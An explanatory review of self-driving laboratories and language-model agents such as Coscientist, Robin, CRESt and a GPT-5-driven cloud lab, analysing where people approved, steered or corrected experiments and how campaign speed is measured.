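Robots built each gene, produced the protein and measured the temperature at which ten minutes of heating destroyed half its activity. The software then checked that the gene had formed, that the measurements followed the expected curves and that the activity was above background. If a test failed any check, the enzyme went back into the pool. The software made this decision using a rule that people had written in advance, whereas the researcher made it by hand in Liu and colleagues' campaign.

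These checks missed two faulty results, both of which reported a heat tolerance for an enzyme that didn't work. The researchers left the errors in place to see whether the agents would recover. This was a sign-off on results, because people could have corrected the data and chose not to. Their stated reason suggests that they noticed the errors during the campaign, but they do not say when.

All four agents went on to find heat-tolerant enzymes. Agent 3 found its first by round 7, two rounds after its false result, while Agent 1 got a false result in round 10 and needed 17 rounds. We can't tell how much the errors slowed the agents, because their speeds varied widely anyway. Agent 2 had no false result of this kind, yet found no working enzyme until round 8. A person reviewing its progress after round 7 might reasonably have ended its search, which later succeeded.

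Rapp and colleagues mention no approval or refusal of a proposed round, and describe the system as working "without human intervention, feedback or subjectivity". They used an in-house robot and a commercial cloud laboratory, where customers send experiments to the company's machines. A round took about 10 hours at the cloud laboratory, split over two days, and the team estimated that 20 rounds run continuously would take one or two weeks. The campaign actually took just under six months, including a single pause of two and a half months when shipping delays held up supplies.

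At 10 hours a round, the 20 rounds needed about 200 hours of machine time, less than 5% of the six months. Even at two days a round, they would have taken only 40 days, which together with the shipping pause leaves about two months. The team attributes its delays to system downtime, robot malfunctions and restocking, but doesn't say how much time each took. A reviewer who spent a whole working day on each round would have added about four weeks, less than half the length of the shipping pause.

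Rapp and colleagues note that two earlier automated systems in biology completed only two and three rounds. They argue that more autonomous systems can complete more rounds because they don't have to wait for slow human intervention. That is plausible, but their own system, SAMPLE, was slow even without an approval step. It took about six months, and they estimate that people using standard methods would have needed 6 to 12 months for similar experiments. They expect to complete 20 rounds in two months with better planning.

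After the search, people produced the best enzyme each agent had found in bacteria and tested it with standard laboratory methods. All four enzymes tolerated heat better than Bgl3, two of them by nearly 10 °C. The gains were smaller than those measured on the automated system, which the team attributes to differences in how the proteins were made and tested.

### CAMEO and its expert

A person took part in every round of CAMEO, mainly to do analysis. The program searched for a material that a laser can switch between a glassy and a crystalline state. The two states let through different amounts of light, so a device can use them to store information. Kusne and colleagues wanted the states to differ as much as possible in bandgap (the minimum energy an electron needs to move freely through a material), because a large difference gives a strong optical contrast.

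Before the run, people deposited germanium, antimony and tellurium on silicon wafers in 177 small patches, each with a different composition. They chose a range near known memory materials where data were sparse, and took optical measurements of every patch in both states. CAMEO could choose only among these patches when selecting what to study.

The software first used X-rays to map which crystal structures formed where. It compared each map with the one from four rounds earlier and, once the two matched by at least 80%, started looking for the best material. It scored each blend by adding the predicted bandgap difference, the weighted uncertainty of that prediction, and γd, where d is the distance to the nearest boundary between structures. Eve's software had likewise added predicted drug activity to its weighted uncertainty.

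People set the 80% threshold and γ beforehand, but the article is unclear about what γ was meant to do. It describes the search as favouring blends near boundaries, yet it gives γ as 10 and defines positive values as favouring the middle of a region. The same γ applied to every choice in the second stage, so anyone reproducing the search would need to know which description was right.

In each round, CAMEO selected a patch, moved the X-ray beam to it and displayed its choice to an expert. The expert worked out the bandgap difference from the earlier optical data, adjusting the fit by hand, and entered the answer. An X-ray exposure lasted 15 seconds, but the expert could take up to 20 minutes. If every round took the expert that long, this work would account for more than six of the roughly ten hours.

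The run clearly waited for a person, though not for permission. X-ray measurement of the patch CAMEO had just selected went ahead while the expert worked. Fitting the optical data required judgement, and the software used the answer to choose the next patch, so the expert had some influence over the results. Readers can infer from the description of the fitting that the expert was signing off on results one sample at a time, although the article does not call this approval.

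Kusne and colleagues also gave the expert a more open-ended role. CAMEO displayed its current map, its predictions and their uncertainties, and the expert could "optionally" provide guidance. In the main text, the team doesn't say what guidance, if any, the expert gave during this run. Nor does it say there that the expert could veto a proposed patch or ever rejected one.

The main text also does not report a measured effect of human guidance. The team compared CAMEO with a standard Bayesian method by replaying the stored measurements 100 times for each. CAMEO's average lead peaked at about 35 rounds, 25 of which came from using the raw optical data to help draw the map. To measure the value of an expert's advice, the team would have had to run the search with and without it from the same starting points, and count both the rounds and the expert's time.

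These replays also suggest that the live run went unusually well. It found the best blend in round 19, whereas only 31% of the replays came within 1% of the optimum in their first 20 rounds. The comparison isn't exact, because the live run started at the centre of the range and the replays started at random. Finding the best blend took ten hours, but the researchers could be sure it was the best of the 177 only after measuring the rest, so someone deciding whether to stop at round 19 would not have known.

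The team compares these ten hours with more than 90 for the full set. Both come to about half an hour per patch, so the saving came from studying fewer patches. Measuring and mapping a patch with the synchrotron (the powerful X-ray source used for the live run) took about a minute. If software had extracted each bandgap within that minute, all 177 patches would have taken roughly three hours. Choosing patches carefully therefore saved so much time in large part because the expert's analysis was slow.

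Kusne and colleagues call this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", but the phrase doesn't always mean that people control the next experiment. In the University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026), which announces a synthesis robot costing about $5,000, the phrase refers to an option for analysing the products. AlphaGalileo's *RoboChem Flex* explains that a low-cost module collects samples for people to analyse on existing instruments, which research groups often share. A queue for one of those instruments could delay the next round even if nobody wanted to review that round.

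### Buying reagents in the dye search

The MIT dye project had a more explicit checkpoint. A conference abstract, *Demonstration of Closed-Loop Machine-Learning-Guided Experimental Platform* (2022), describes software that selected compounds and coordinated their synthesis, purification and measurement "with only a single human checkpoint for reagent purchasing". This counts as a sign-off point because a person who refused to buy an expensive or hazardous reagent would prevent the platform from making any molecule that needed it, unless the software found another route.

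It is less clear how much each purchasing decision covered. Koscher and colleagues report 294 molecules over three automatic iterations. If people approved one order per iteration, each approval covered an average of 98 molecules that the platform made, plus any that failed. But molecules that needed only chemicals already in stock might not have needed purchase approval. The conference abstract has no information on refused purchases or how long the checkpoint took. It also predates the journal article by a year, so the arrangement may have changed before the campaign ended.

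Approving an order may also take far less time than delivering it. If a chemist approves a list in an hour and the supplier takes two weeks to deliver, removing the approval step would save only an hour.

People shaped the search well before any order. The journal article covers four scaffolds, the fixed cores to which the platform attached different chemical groups. A conference abstract by Koscher, Bilodeau and Jensen (2022), *Molecular Discovery with Limited Human Input*, describes choosing the scaffold as the work automation would leave to medicinal chemists. It lists three properties to test: how a molecule divides between water and an oily liquid, its optical spectrum, and its toxicity to human cells. In the journal article, resistance to damage from light and oxygen replaces toxicity. As far as either description shows, the software did not make this change.

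Once the platform had its reagents, the software made many choices that a chemist would normally make at the bench. According to the Jensen Lab's *Toward autonomous molecular discovery*, the program ASKCOS proposed synthesis routes, and other algorithms, some of which followed fixed rules, made up for weaknesses in the reaction conditions it suggested. The 2022 description of the platform adds that the instruments' control programs could choose between filtering a mixture and separating it with a second liquid, and could add steps to recover from a poor reaction. The review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* lists the equipment this software controlled, including a robot arm, a liquid handler, a high-temperature reactor and a plate reader. Machines therefore did much of the routine manual work, while people kept control over spending.

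The preprint, *Autonomous, multi-property-driven molecular discovery* (2023), reports 312 molecules, while the journal article reports 294. Neither abstract explains the difference. It could reflect a stricter rule for accepting a molecule or a different way of counting, so it shouldn't be treated as 18 human rejections.

### One planner for five laboratories

Strieth-Kalthoff and co-workers coordinated laboratories in different parts of the world. Their preprint's abstract describes a cloud-based planner that directed robotic synthesis and measurement at the different sites. The laboratories worked asynchronously, so one could carry on without waiting for the others to finish the same step. The Acceleration Consortium's *Published in the journal Science, new paper* (2024), from the University of Toronto group that took part, reports six teams and a two-month optimisation campaign.

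Distributing a search across several sites adds points where a person may have to release the work. Even if the planner selects a molecule without approval, staff at each site may still have to accept the job, load the ingredients or send the product elsewhere. The abstract doesn't mention whether anyone could decline a job or whether the planner ever waited for a decision. The word "closed-loop" in the title doesn't settle this, because results can feed back to the software even if the work pauses for a person at every site.

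Shipping caused delays here too. After the search, the Vancouver team made larger amounts of the selected materials and sent them to Japan, where researchers built and tested the final devices. Somebody had to select those materials, so this step probably included a sign-off on results, but the transport was only a delay. Asynchronous work can reduce the effect of such delays during a search, because the other laboratories can make or measure something else in the meantime. SAMPLE could not do this when its shipment was late, so all work stopped for two and a half months.

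The two months therefore can't be divided into machine time, shipping and human decisions. The figure is also for the optimisation campaign, so it may leave out the larger-scale synthesis and the device tests.

People sometimes choose the batches in these laboratories. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a project on a platform built by the research group of Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who directs the Acceleration Consortium. The researchers write that their "primary role was to design candidate molecules and organize experimental batches". Unlike in the organic-laser search, no cloud planner chose the molecules. Robots dispensed reagents, ran reactions and measured optical properties. When people compose the batches themselves, there is little need for a separate approval step.

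### Selection between rounds in newer work

Reports of newer campaigns without language models are no clearer about whether a person approved each batch before it ran. *Algorithm-driven, phenotype-directed bioactive molecular discovery* describes a two-round search for molecules that change the appearance of living cells. Algorithms designed both batches, and machines set up the reactions, purified the products and placed them on plates for testing. The second round combined and modified structures that had worked in the first. The summary does not mention a person reviewing the second batch before the machines ran it.

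*Deep learning directed synthesis of fluid ferroelectric materials* describes a choice between rounds in more detail. Its models generated candidate liquid crystals with an unusual electrical order. Researchers made some of them, and the results went into the training data for a second round, in which the models generated two sets of candidates. Two molecules from the second set were chosen because they looked practical to make and the models' predictions for them had high confidence. Both showed the intended behaviour.

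That is a useful record of a release decision because it includes the number of molecules selected and the reasons. But it doesn't identify who selected them. A chemist could have judged which molecules were practical to make, or a program could have scored them. The study also doesn't describe its synthesis as the work of a robotic laboratory, so it is a better example of how to report a choice between rounds than of what happens in a self-driving laboratory.

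The 2026 campaign by Liu and colleagues, which used a language-model agent, remains better documented than any of these.

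## Chemistry and biology agents driven by language models

In most of the campaigns described so far, software only chose values for a procedure that people had written. Ada's optimiser, for example, chose four values, and a fixed program used them to make a film. A language model can also write the plan and the robot's instructions. Researchers call such a system an agent if the model can run other programs and act on what they return. An agent produces more that people could check before an experiment starts.

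### From a written request to a running robot

A group at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, an early example of such an agent, around OpenAI's GPT-4. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a user typing a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". (A Suzuki reaction uses a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based fragments.) GPT-4 replies with a command, known as a "tool call", to search the web, run a calculation, look something up in the equipment's manual or run an experiment. Another program carries out the command and returns the output as if it were a new message from the user, and GPT-4 then issues its next command.

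To write instructions for a robot, a model needs information about the commands the robot accepts. Coscientist's search software converted each section of the robot's manual into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then retrieved the sections closest to GPT-4's query. This let GPT-4 program a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 once got the name of a command wrong, then consulted the manual and wrote a corrected program, which ran successfully.

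A person could sign off on the prompt, the plan, the generated code, the physical run or the interpretation of the results. People can review plans and code before the run, between batches or for each experiment. The mistakes they can catch depend on what they review. Someone reading the plan might notice an unsuitable reagent, but could not see that the code dispenses 2 millilitres instead of the planned 2 microlitres. Someone reading the code might spot the wrong volume but not know enough chemistry to question the reagent.

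Five well-known systems divided the work between models, robots and people in different ways.

| System | Goal | Who chose the experiments | Who did the bench work | Size of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Carry out two types of palladium-catalysed reaction | GPT-4, from reagents people supplied | A robot; people moved the plates | Two types of reaction, with no second round |
| ChemCrow | Varied by task | GPT-4, using 18 tools | A robotic platform could carry out syntheses | 14 use cases, some without laboratory work |
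| Robin | Find a drug for one eye disease | Language models proposed and ranked drugs; people picked from the list | People | Two rounds of drug tests and one experiment on gene activity |
| CRESt | Find a better fuel-cell catalyst | A Bayesian optimiser, in a space that a language model helped to define | Robots; people fixed most faults | Over 900 chemistries in three months |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | Cut the cost of making one protein | GPT-5, from reagents people supplied | Robots; people prepared and loaded materials | Six rounds and 480 plates in six months |

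### Coscientist: manual plates and stored data

The Carnegie Mellon team asked Coscientist for a Suzuki reaction and a Sonogashira reaction, another way of joining carbon fragments with palladium. They supplied a plate of possible ingredients, including two catalysts, two bases and several reaction partners. GPT-4 looked up conditions, chose ingredients, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program. Its choices varied from run to run, but it never made the basic error of putting phenylboronic acid, a Suzuki ingredient, into a Sonogashira reaction.

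People moved the plates by hand, but Boiko and colleagues state that "no human decision-making was involved". This is therefore one of the few cases where a reader can record the human step as manual labour without having to infer it. The statement covers only the design and the run, since people had already decided what went on the plate. It also doesn't rule out that someone read the program before starting the robot and found nothing to change.

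Mass spectrometry then gave signals that matched pure samples of the expected products. The team does not say that Coscientist made this comparison, so people presumably made it and accepted the result. The team also does not describe feeding the outcome back to GPT-4 to choose another reaction, so the demonstration wasn't a closed loop, even though a model designed the experiment and a robot ran it.

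In a simpler test, Coscientist had to work out which of three wells held red liquid, which yellow and which blue. It prepared samples, requested absorbance measurements and wrote code to analyse them, but it identified the colours only after a person helped with the interpretation by prompting it to think about how different colours absorb light.

Another test used a commercial cloud laboratory. GPT-4 wrote valid code to analyse a caffeine sample, and the laboratory's own software filled in the remaining settings. The results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample. Having a person review the code could not have prevented this, because the code was fine.

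For the "successful reaction optimization" reported in the abstract of the Coscientist article, GPT-4 searched two existing data sets rather than running new reactions on a robot. The data sets already held the yield for every combination of conditions. GPT-4 named a combination, received the stored yield and tried again, for up to 20 turns. Twenty turns were enough to try 5.2% of one data set and 6.9% of the other.

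The team scored each turn by its normalised advantage, (y − m)/(M − m), where y is the yield, m the average yield in the data set and M the highest. If the average is 40% and the highest 90%, a yield of 65% scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored higher than standard Bayesian optimisation on the Suzuki data. Giving it ten random yields at the start improved its first guesses, but it reached about the same best score without them. These results suggest that GPT-4 chose conditions well, but they don't measure laboratory speed, because the team made no compounds in this test.

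Boiko and colleagues withheld the full code and prompts because of safety concerns, and planned to release them once the United States had regulations for AI in science. They published examples and a simpler implementation, and the journal's referees could use the system. People had most of their influence through the prompts, which outside readers still can't fully check.

### ChemCrow's tools

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes a similar system, in which GPT-4 could use 18 tools to search the literature, examine molecules, plan reactions and send work to a robotic synthesis platform. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) counts 17 tools and notes that experts designed them. GPT-4 picks a tool, reads its output and picks another until it has an answer. Choosing the tools was an early sign-off, since the model could act in a laboratory only through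 them.

The team presents ChemCrow both as an assistant to expert chemists and as a way for non-experts to get accurate chemical information. A non-expert's sign-off means less than an expert's on the same plan, because the non-expert is mostly trusting the tools, while the expert can judge whether the proposed synthesis makes sense.

The 14 use cases include desk work, such as searching for molecules that act in similar ways, so 14 is not the number of experiments. The connection to a robot shows that the system could start a synthesis, but not who approved each one.

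### Robin: people at the bench

People did all the bench work for Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Language models reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, with a laboratory test for each. Another model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was a test of phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye swallow debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on phagocytosis, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way.

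Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and the judging model compared the drugs in 300 of them, chosen at random. Software then fitted a strength s to each drug so that the probability of drug A beating drug B is s_A/(s_A + s_B). A drug with strength 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with a drug of strength 1.

Experts influenced these rankings in advance by comparing pairs of Robin's proposals. Another language model then turned their preferences into instructions for the judge. On average, the judge's top ten included 7.25 of the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This suggests that a single expert's approval of such a list is a fairly noisy check, though it doesn't mean the judge was right more often.

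*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a common template in which a language model both proposes and judges ideas. It groups Robin with Google's Co-Scientist, another system for generating hypotheses. In this setup, people who review only the top-ranked ideas may never consider those the model ranked lowest.

In the first round, the FutureHouse team tested the top five drugs on Robin's list but changed the test. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, which are close to what they swallow in the eye. The team instead used beads that glow inside the cell's digestive compartment, because those were available. This sign-off on the protocol affected how every drug was evaluated, since a drug could help cells swallow beads without helping them clear debris from the eye equally well. People also had to work out the practical details of the experiments,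 because Robin produced only outlines.

One of those details, the concentration of each drug, may have affected which drug performed best. The team looked up a suitable concentration for each drug and used the highest if they found several. The best drug in the first round was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed more candidates, and people tested ten of them. Ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor approved in Japan for glaucoma, did better than Y-27632. But the team tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so the dose may explain some of the difference. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison needs other doses and longer incubation.

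Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. The team describes one difference in method, the person's subtraction of background fluorescence, but says this background was minimal, so the subtraction seems unlikely to explain the gap. Both analyses found that the drug had an effect, so the human check supports the choice of ripasudil but not the 7.5-fold figure.

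Finch's results can vary between runs on identical data, so Robin can launch ten analyses and keep what most of them agree on. This protects against one odd run but would not expose a mistake that all the runs share. In a gene activity experiment Robin proposed, a person matched the raw readings to the human genome before Finch compared the treated and untreated cells. Finch found that Y-27632 roughly tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats.

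The number of drugs tested is uncertain because *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten for the first round, whereas the preprint gives five. The preprint lists concentrations for 21 compounds, two of which the team used together, making 20 treatments. That total would fit two rounds of ten better than a round of five and a round of ten.

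FutureHouse took two and a half months to go from the idea for Robin to a submitted paper. That includes building the software and writing the paper, so the campaign itself was shorter. In each round, the cells needed seven days to mature after filling their wells, and the test took about four hours. If the cells were already growing, the team could have spent several days considering Robin's list without delaying the test.

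In the Robin campaign, people chose the disease, replaced the beads, set the rule for doses and decided how many drugs to test. By Robin's design, they would also decide when a candidate was good enough to stop. Rodriques and colleagues therefore overstate Robin's autonomy when they write that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven" and that people only carried out the physical experiments. The preprint's word "semi-autonomous" is more accurate. When Nature published the Robin and Co-Scientist work in May 2026, Nature Asia reported that both teams expected a scientist always to be in the loop.

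The preprint also shows that sign-off on the plan can move to an earlier stage. Robin began as an agent that chose which tool to call next, but it nearly always called its tools in the same order, so the team rewrote it as a fixed script. After that, there was no new plan to approve for each disease, because the team had already settled the plan when they wrote the script.

### CRESt: a command to begin and advice about faults

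CRESt, from MIT, let researchers run a robotic laboratory by talking to it. According to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, the robots began to prepare and test samples when researchers told CRESt to pursue new recipes. Someone therefore had to release the work, but the article doesn't specify how many recipes each command covered. The campaign's 900 chemistries would have needed about ten commands a day for three months if each covered one recipe, but perhaps only one every week or two if each covered a large batch.

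CRESt chose recipes using a large language model together with Bayesian optimisation. It first represented each possible recipe as a long list of numbers, using information about its ingredients from earlier papers. A statistical method compressed these lists into a few dimensions that captured most of the variation in performance, and Bayesian optimisation chose the next experiment within that smaller space. The language model then received the new results and researchers' comments, and helped redefine the space for the next search.

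Those comments let people influence later recipes without approving any of them. A researcher who remarked that an ingredient behaves badly at a certain temperature could have steered the search away from it. This makes a sign-off hard to find in the record, since the comment might look like conversation.

CRESt also monitored the experiments with cameras. It could detect a sample whose shape was off by a millimetre or a pipette that had moved something out of place, and it suggested fixes by text or voice. The review *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) describes this as autonomously diagnosing and correcting anomalies, but MIT News reports that the researchers adopted some of the suggestions and still did most of the debugging themselves. Relying on the review alone would mean recording an automatic correction where a person probably decided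 how to prepare later samples.

The campaign included 3,500 electrochemical tests and produced an eight-element catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The researchers then used the catalyst in a working fuel cell that contained a quarter of the precious metal of earlier devices. The account leaves out who selected it for that test, though it was presumably the researchers, since the fuel cell test was outside the search.

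Ren's May 2024 thesis, *Accelerating Novel Energy Catalyst Discovery Using Automation, Active Learning, and AI*, gives smaller totals of over 700 chemistries and 1,300 samples. The team may have continued testing, since the article came out more than a year later. One sample can also go through several tests, so the 1,300 samples and 3,500 tests count different things. Ren reports about a tenfold improvement over commercial catalysts, while the article's comparison is with pure palladium.

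### Cell-free protein synthesis: GPT-5 and a cloud laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let a language model choose thousands of mixtures for robots to test. The mixtures were for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells by combining DNA with lysate (the working contents of broken-open cells) and other ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set the goal of making a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

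GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each with 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A validation program checked the layout, the number of copies, whether the volumes were permitted and whether the ingredients were in stock. If a design passed, other software converted it into a run at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. Robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plate and measured the fluorescence, and software returned the results to GPT-5.

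The validation program did much of the checking that a person approving each plate would otherwise have done. People wrote its rules once, and the software applied them to every design. Ginkgo staff also wrote all of the robots' protocols rather than letting GPT-5 write them. GPT-5 could specify a plate's contents but could not invent a new way of handling liquids, so no one had to approve generated robot code.

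Not every design passed, so the team generated twice as many as they needed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, instructed to act as a principal investigator, criticised and scored the designs. In the next two rounds, the team selected valid designs at random. In the last round, software graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. The second model had the role of a senior scientist who signs off on a junior colleague's plan, but the team could not establish that it helped. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

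Smith and colleagues do not mention a person approving or refusing individual plates. They describe in detail how they selected designs, so it is fairly safe to infer that no one did. However, two OpenAI researchers ran the design process and six Ginkgo employees monitored the laboratory remotely, so some of them could presumably have stopped a plate.

Two of the 480 plates had serious design errors, which the team discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 had changed the required amount of a basic buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The team added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 had written code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, which made the volumes a thousand times too small. The wells received only two of the variable ingredients, glucose and ribose, and made no protein.

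The team cites this error rate, below 1%, as evidence that the model rarely hallucinated. The rate covers only plates that passed the validation program, so GPT-5's own error rate was higher. Human review might have caught the sugar-only plate, since the missing ingredients would have been obvious. But checking all 480 plates at five minutes each would have taken a person 40 hours and saved at most two plates.

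People made more important decisions around the rounds, as this table shows. The team numbered the rounds from zero.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed before or during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stock solutions so that robots could dispense them accurately |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
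| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Changed the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 web access, a computer, more data and a leading rival study |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced the experts' rubric |

The mixtures add up to 28,008, although the team gives a total of 29,527 for the same six rounds and doesn't explain the difference.

The team chose the new ingredients from GPT-5's proposals. In its notes on each set of results, GPT-5 suggested so many additions that the team asked it to rank them, then bought what they could find. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not commercially available, so they never entered the candidate space. The team made the final decision on each purchase, but most of the suggestions they rejected seem to have been dropped because the ingredients were unavailable.

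Notes from round 0 also prompted the changes to the stock solutions. GPT-5 had written that supposedly identical wells gave very different results, with a typical spread of over 40% of the average on some plates. Ginkgo staff diluted some solutions, replaced one sugar and made another solution more alkaline to stop ingredients settling out. They tested the changes by hand, and the median spread fell to 17%.

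Performance improved sharply in round 3, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 had gained access to tools and to the rival study by Olsen and co-workers, which described the best recipe so far. The laboratory had also switched to better lysate and a different piece of DNA. To separate these effects, the team would have had to run the old and new versions side by side.

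The first three rounds took four months and the last three took two, so the laboratory went from running about 60 plates a month to about 120. Plates normally incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so incubation alone can't explain why the early rounds took so long. Reformulating solutions and obtaining ingredients probably took some of that time, but the team does not report how long each step took.

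OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports larger totals for the six rounds, with more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues report similar totals for all their work but assign only 480 plates to the rounds. The 480-plate figure is safer for calculating throughput.

### Who produced the 40% saving

The best recipe made protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of Olsen and co-workers' recipe. The headline $422 figure comes from small tubes that people prepared and tested by hand, which let in more oxygen than the robots' plates. The recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 on a 384-well plate, just above the roughly 0.25 estimated for the older recipe. The robots found the candidate recipes, and people decided which ones to retest. After round 3, for instance, the team grouped similar recipes and took low-cost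 ones from different groups.

People also seem to have fixed the amounts of lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients, which made up over 90% of the cost of Olsen's older recipe. The new standard reaction contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 per gram. The new recipe's figures imply a cost of about $1,283 per litre, which is $393 less.

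The robots added the same amounts of lysate and DNA to every standard reaction, following protocols that Ginkgo staff had written, so GPT-5 probably did not choose those amounts. The team reports that the cost of the remaining ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If the $26 figure is for the recipe that saved $393 per litre, these ingredients account for about $65 of that saving, and lysate and DNA for the rest.

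The higher yield reduced the cost per gram almost as much as the cheaper mixture did. The increase in yield is more attributable to GPT-5, because it had to find mixtures that worked with less lysate and DNA. The improved lysate that people introduced before round 3 may also have helped.

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. This reasonably describes the work inside a round, but omits the new ingredients, tools and DNA that people introduced between rounds. OpenAI lists as a limitation that protocol improvements required human oversight.

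People also helped interpret the results. After the last round, GPT-5 proposed general lessons "guided by human input", and the team recalculated the typical yields supporting them. One lesson was that spermidine, a cheap additive, raises the yield. Mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures received spermidine and may have added it to those that were already promising. The team calls the lessons plausible and says they need further experiments.

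The team also tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins. Six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive method detected nine. The saving therefore applies to the protein that people chose at the start, and other proteins may need their own search.

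## How to compare speed when people approved different things

The protein-synthesis paper reports the number of plates, the A-Lab paper reports compounds per day, and the mobile-robot paper reports the days of a researcher's time that the robot saved. A reader can't convert these figures into one another, and a human approval step may change one without changing the others. Readers therefore need to know which kind of speed a paper reports before asking whether people slowed the campaign down.

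### Five measures of speed

Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes per unit of time. Unattended run time is how long a system actually ran without any person acting on it. An acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the tested method needs. Calendar time runs from the start of a campaign to its end and includes nights, weekends, deliveries and repairs. Confirmed results per day is the number of results that people still accept after checking them, divided by the length of the campaign in days.

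| Measure | Example | What human approval can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | A-Lab: 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day | Lowers it if machines stand idle during approval |
| Unattended run time | Agent tested by Liu and colleagues: 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from the researcher | Ends it at every approval, however quick |
| Acceleration factor | Ada, in simulation: about 100 | Waiting has no effect; refusing or replacing experiments can change it |
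| Calendar time | SAMPLE: just under six months | Lengthens it whenever work waits |
| Confirmed results per day | A-Lab: 36 compounds in 17 days, or about two a day | Acceptance rules change the count; waiting changes the number of days |

Of the five measures, confirmed results per day is the closest to what most readers want to know, but it works only for campaigns with many separate targets. The mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days to find one good mixture, so it scores low on this measure, but that doesn't mean it was slower than the A-Lab. The result also depends on which days are counted. The A-Lab's figure excludes the two years it took to settle the number of confirmed results.

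Papers often give the speed a machine could reach instead of the speed it reached. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) recommends reporting both. Its seven performance measures are throughput, operational lifetime (how long a system can keep running), degree of autonomy, precision, material use, the range of conditions the system can reach, and how efficiently it finds good results.

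One microdroplet reactor could take 1,200 measurements an hour, but the slower reactions studied in it brought the actual rate down to about 100. Waiting for approval played no part in this twelvefold drop. One ingredient also spoiled within two days, so the reactor's demonstrated lifetime was two days without help and up to a month when someone replaced the ingredient. Requiring an approval every two days would have produced the same two lifetimes, so a reader has to find out what the person did to tell the two cases apart.

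Volk and Abolhasani's scale of autonomy has a similar limitation, because it mostly tracks manual labour. In a "piecewise" system, a person carries the data to the algorithm and its choices back to the machines. In a "semi-closed-loop" system, the algorithm and the machines communicate directly, but a person still takes some measurements or resets equipment. A "closed-loop" system needs nobody, and a "self-motivated" one, which did not exist when they wrote, would also set its own goals. Volk and Abolhasani do mention that people running piecewise systems can filter out bad conditions. The label "semi-closed-loop" implies that work waited for a person, but that person may have had no power to refuse an experiment.

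### What an acceleration factor counts

Acceleration factors seem the fairest way to compare laboratories because they don't depend on how fast a robot moves. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies with 63 reported benchmarks. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher when the software had more variables to search.

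The review also covers a related measure called the enhancement factor. This is the best result after a given number of experiments divided by the reference method's best after the same number. If a guided search finds a film with a conductivity of 12 within 20 experiments and a random search reaches 8, the enhancement factor is 1.5. The factor typically peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because a random search eventually finds good results too. For a four-variable search like Ada's, the peak would come at 40 to 80 experiments, and Ada's campaigns averaged about 63.

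An acceleration factor depends heavily on the reference method. Suppose the goal is any result in the top 1% of the candidate space. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A method that typically needs ten therefore has an acceleration factor of about 7. But chemists don't choose experiments at random. Adesiji and colleagues tabulate 33 acceleration factors. Random search is the reference for 19 of them, and the median of those 19 is 5. Only two use people's choices as the reference, and both are 1.3.

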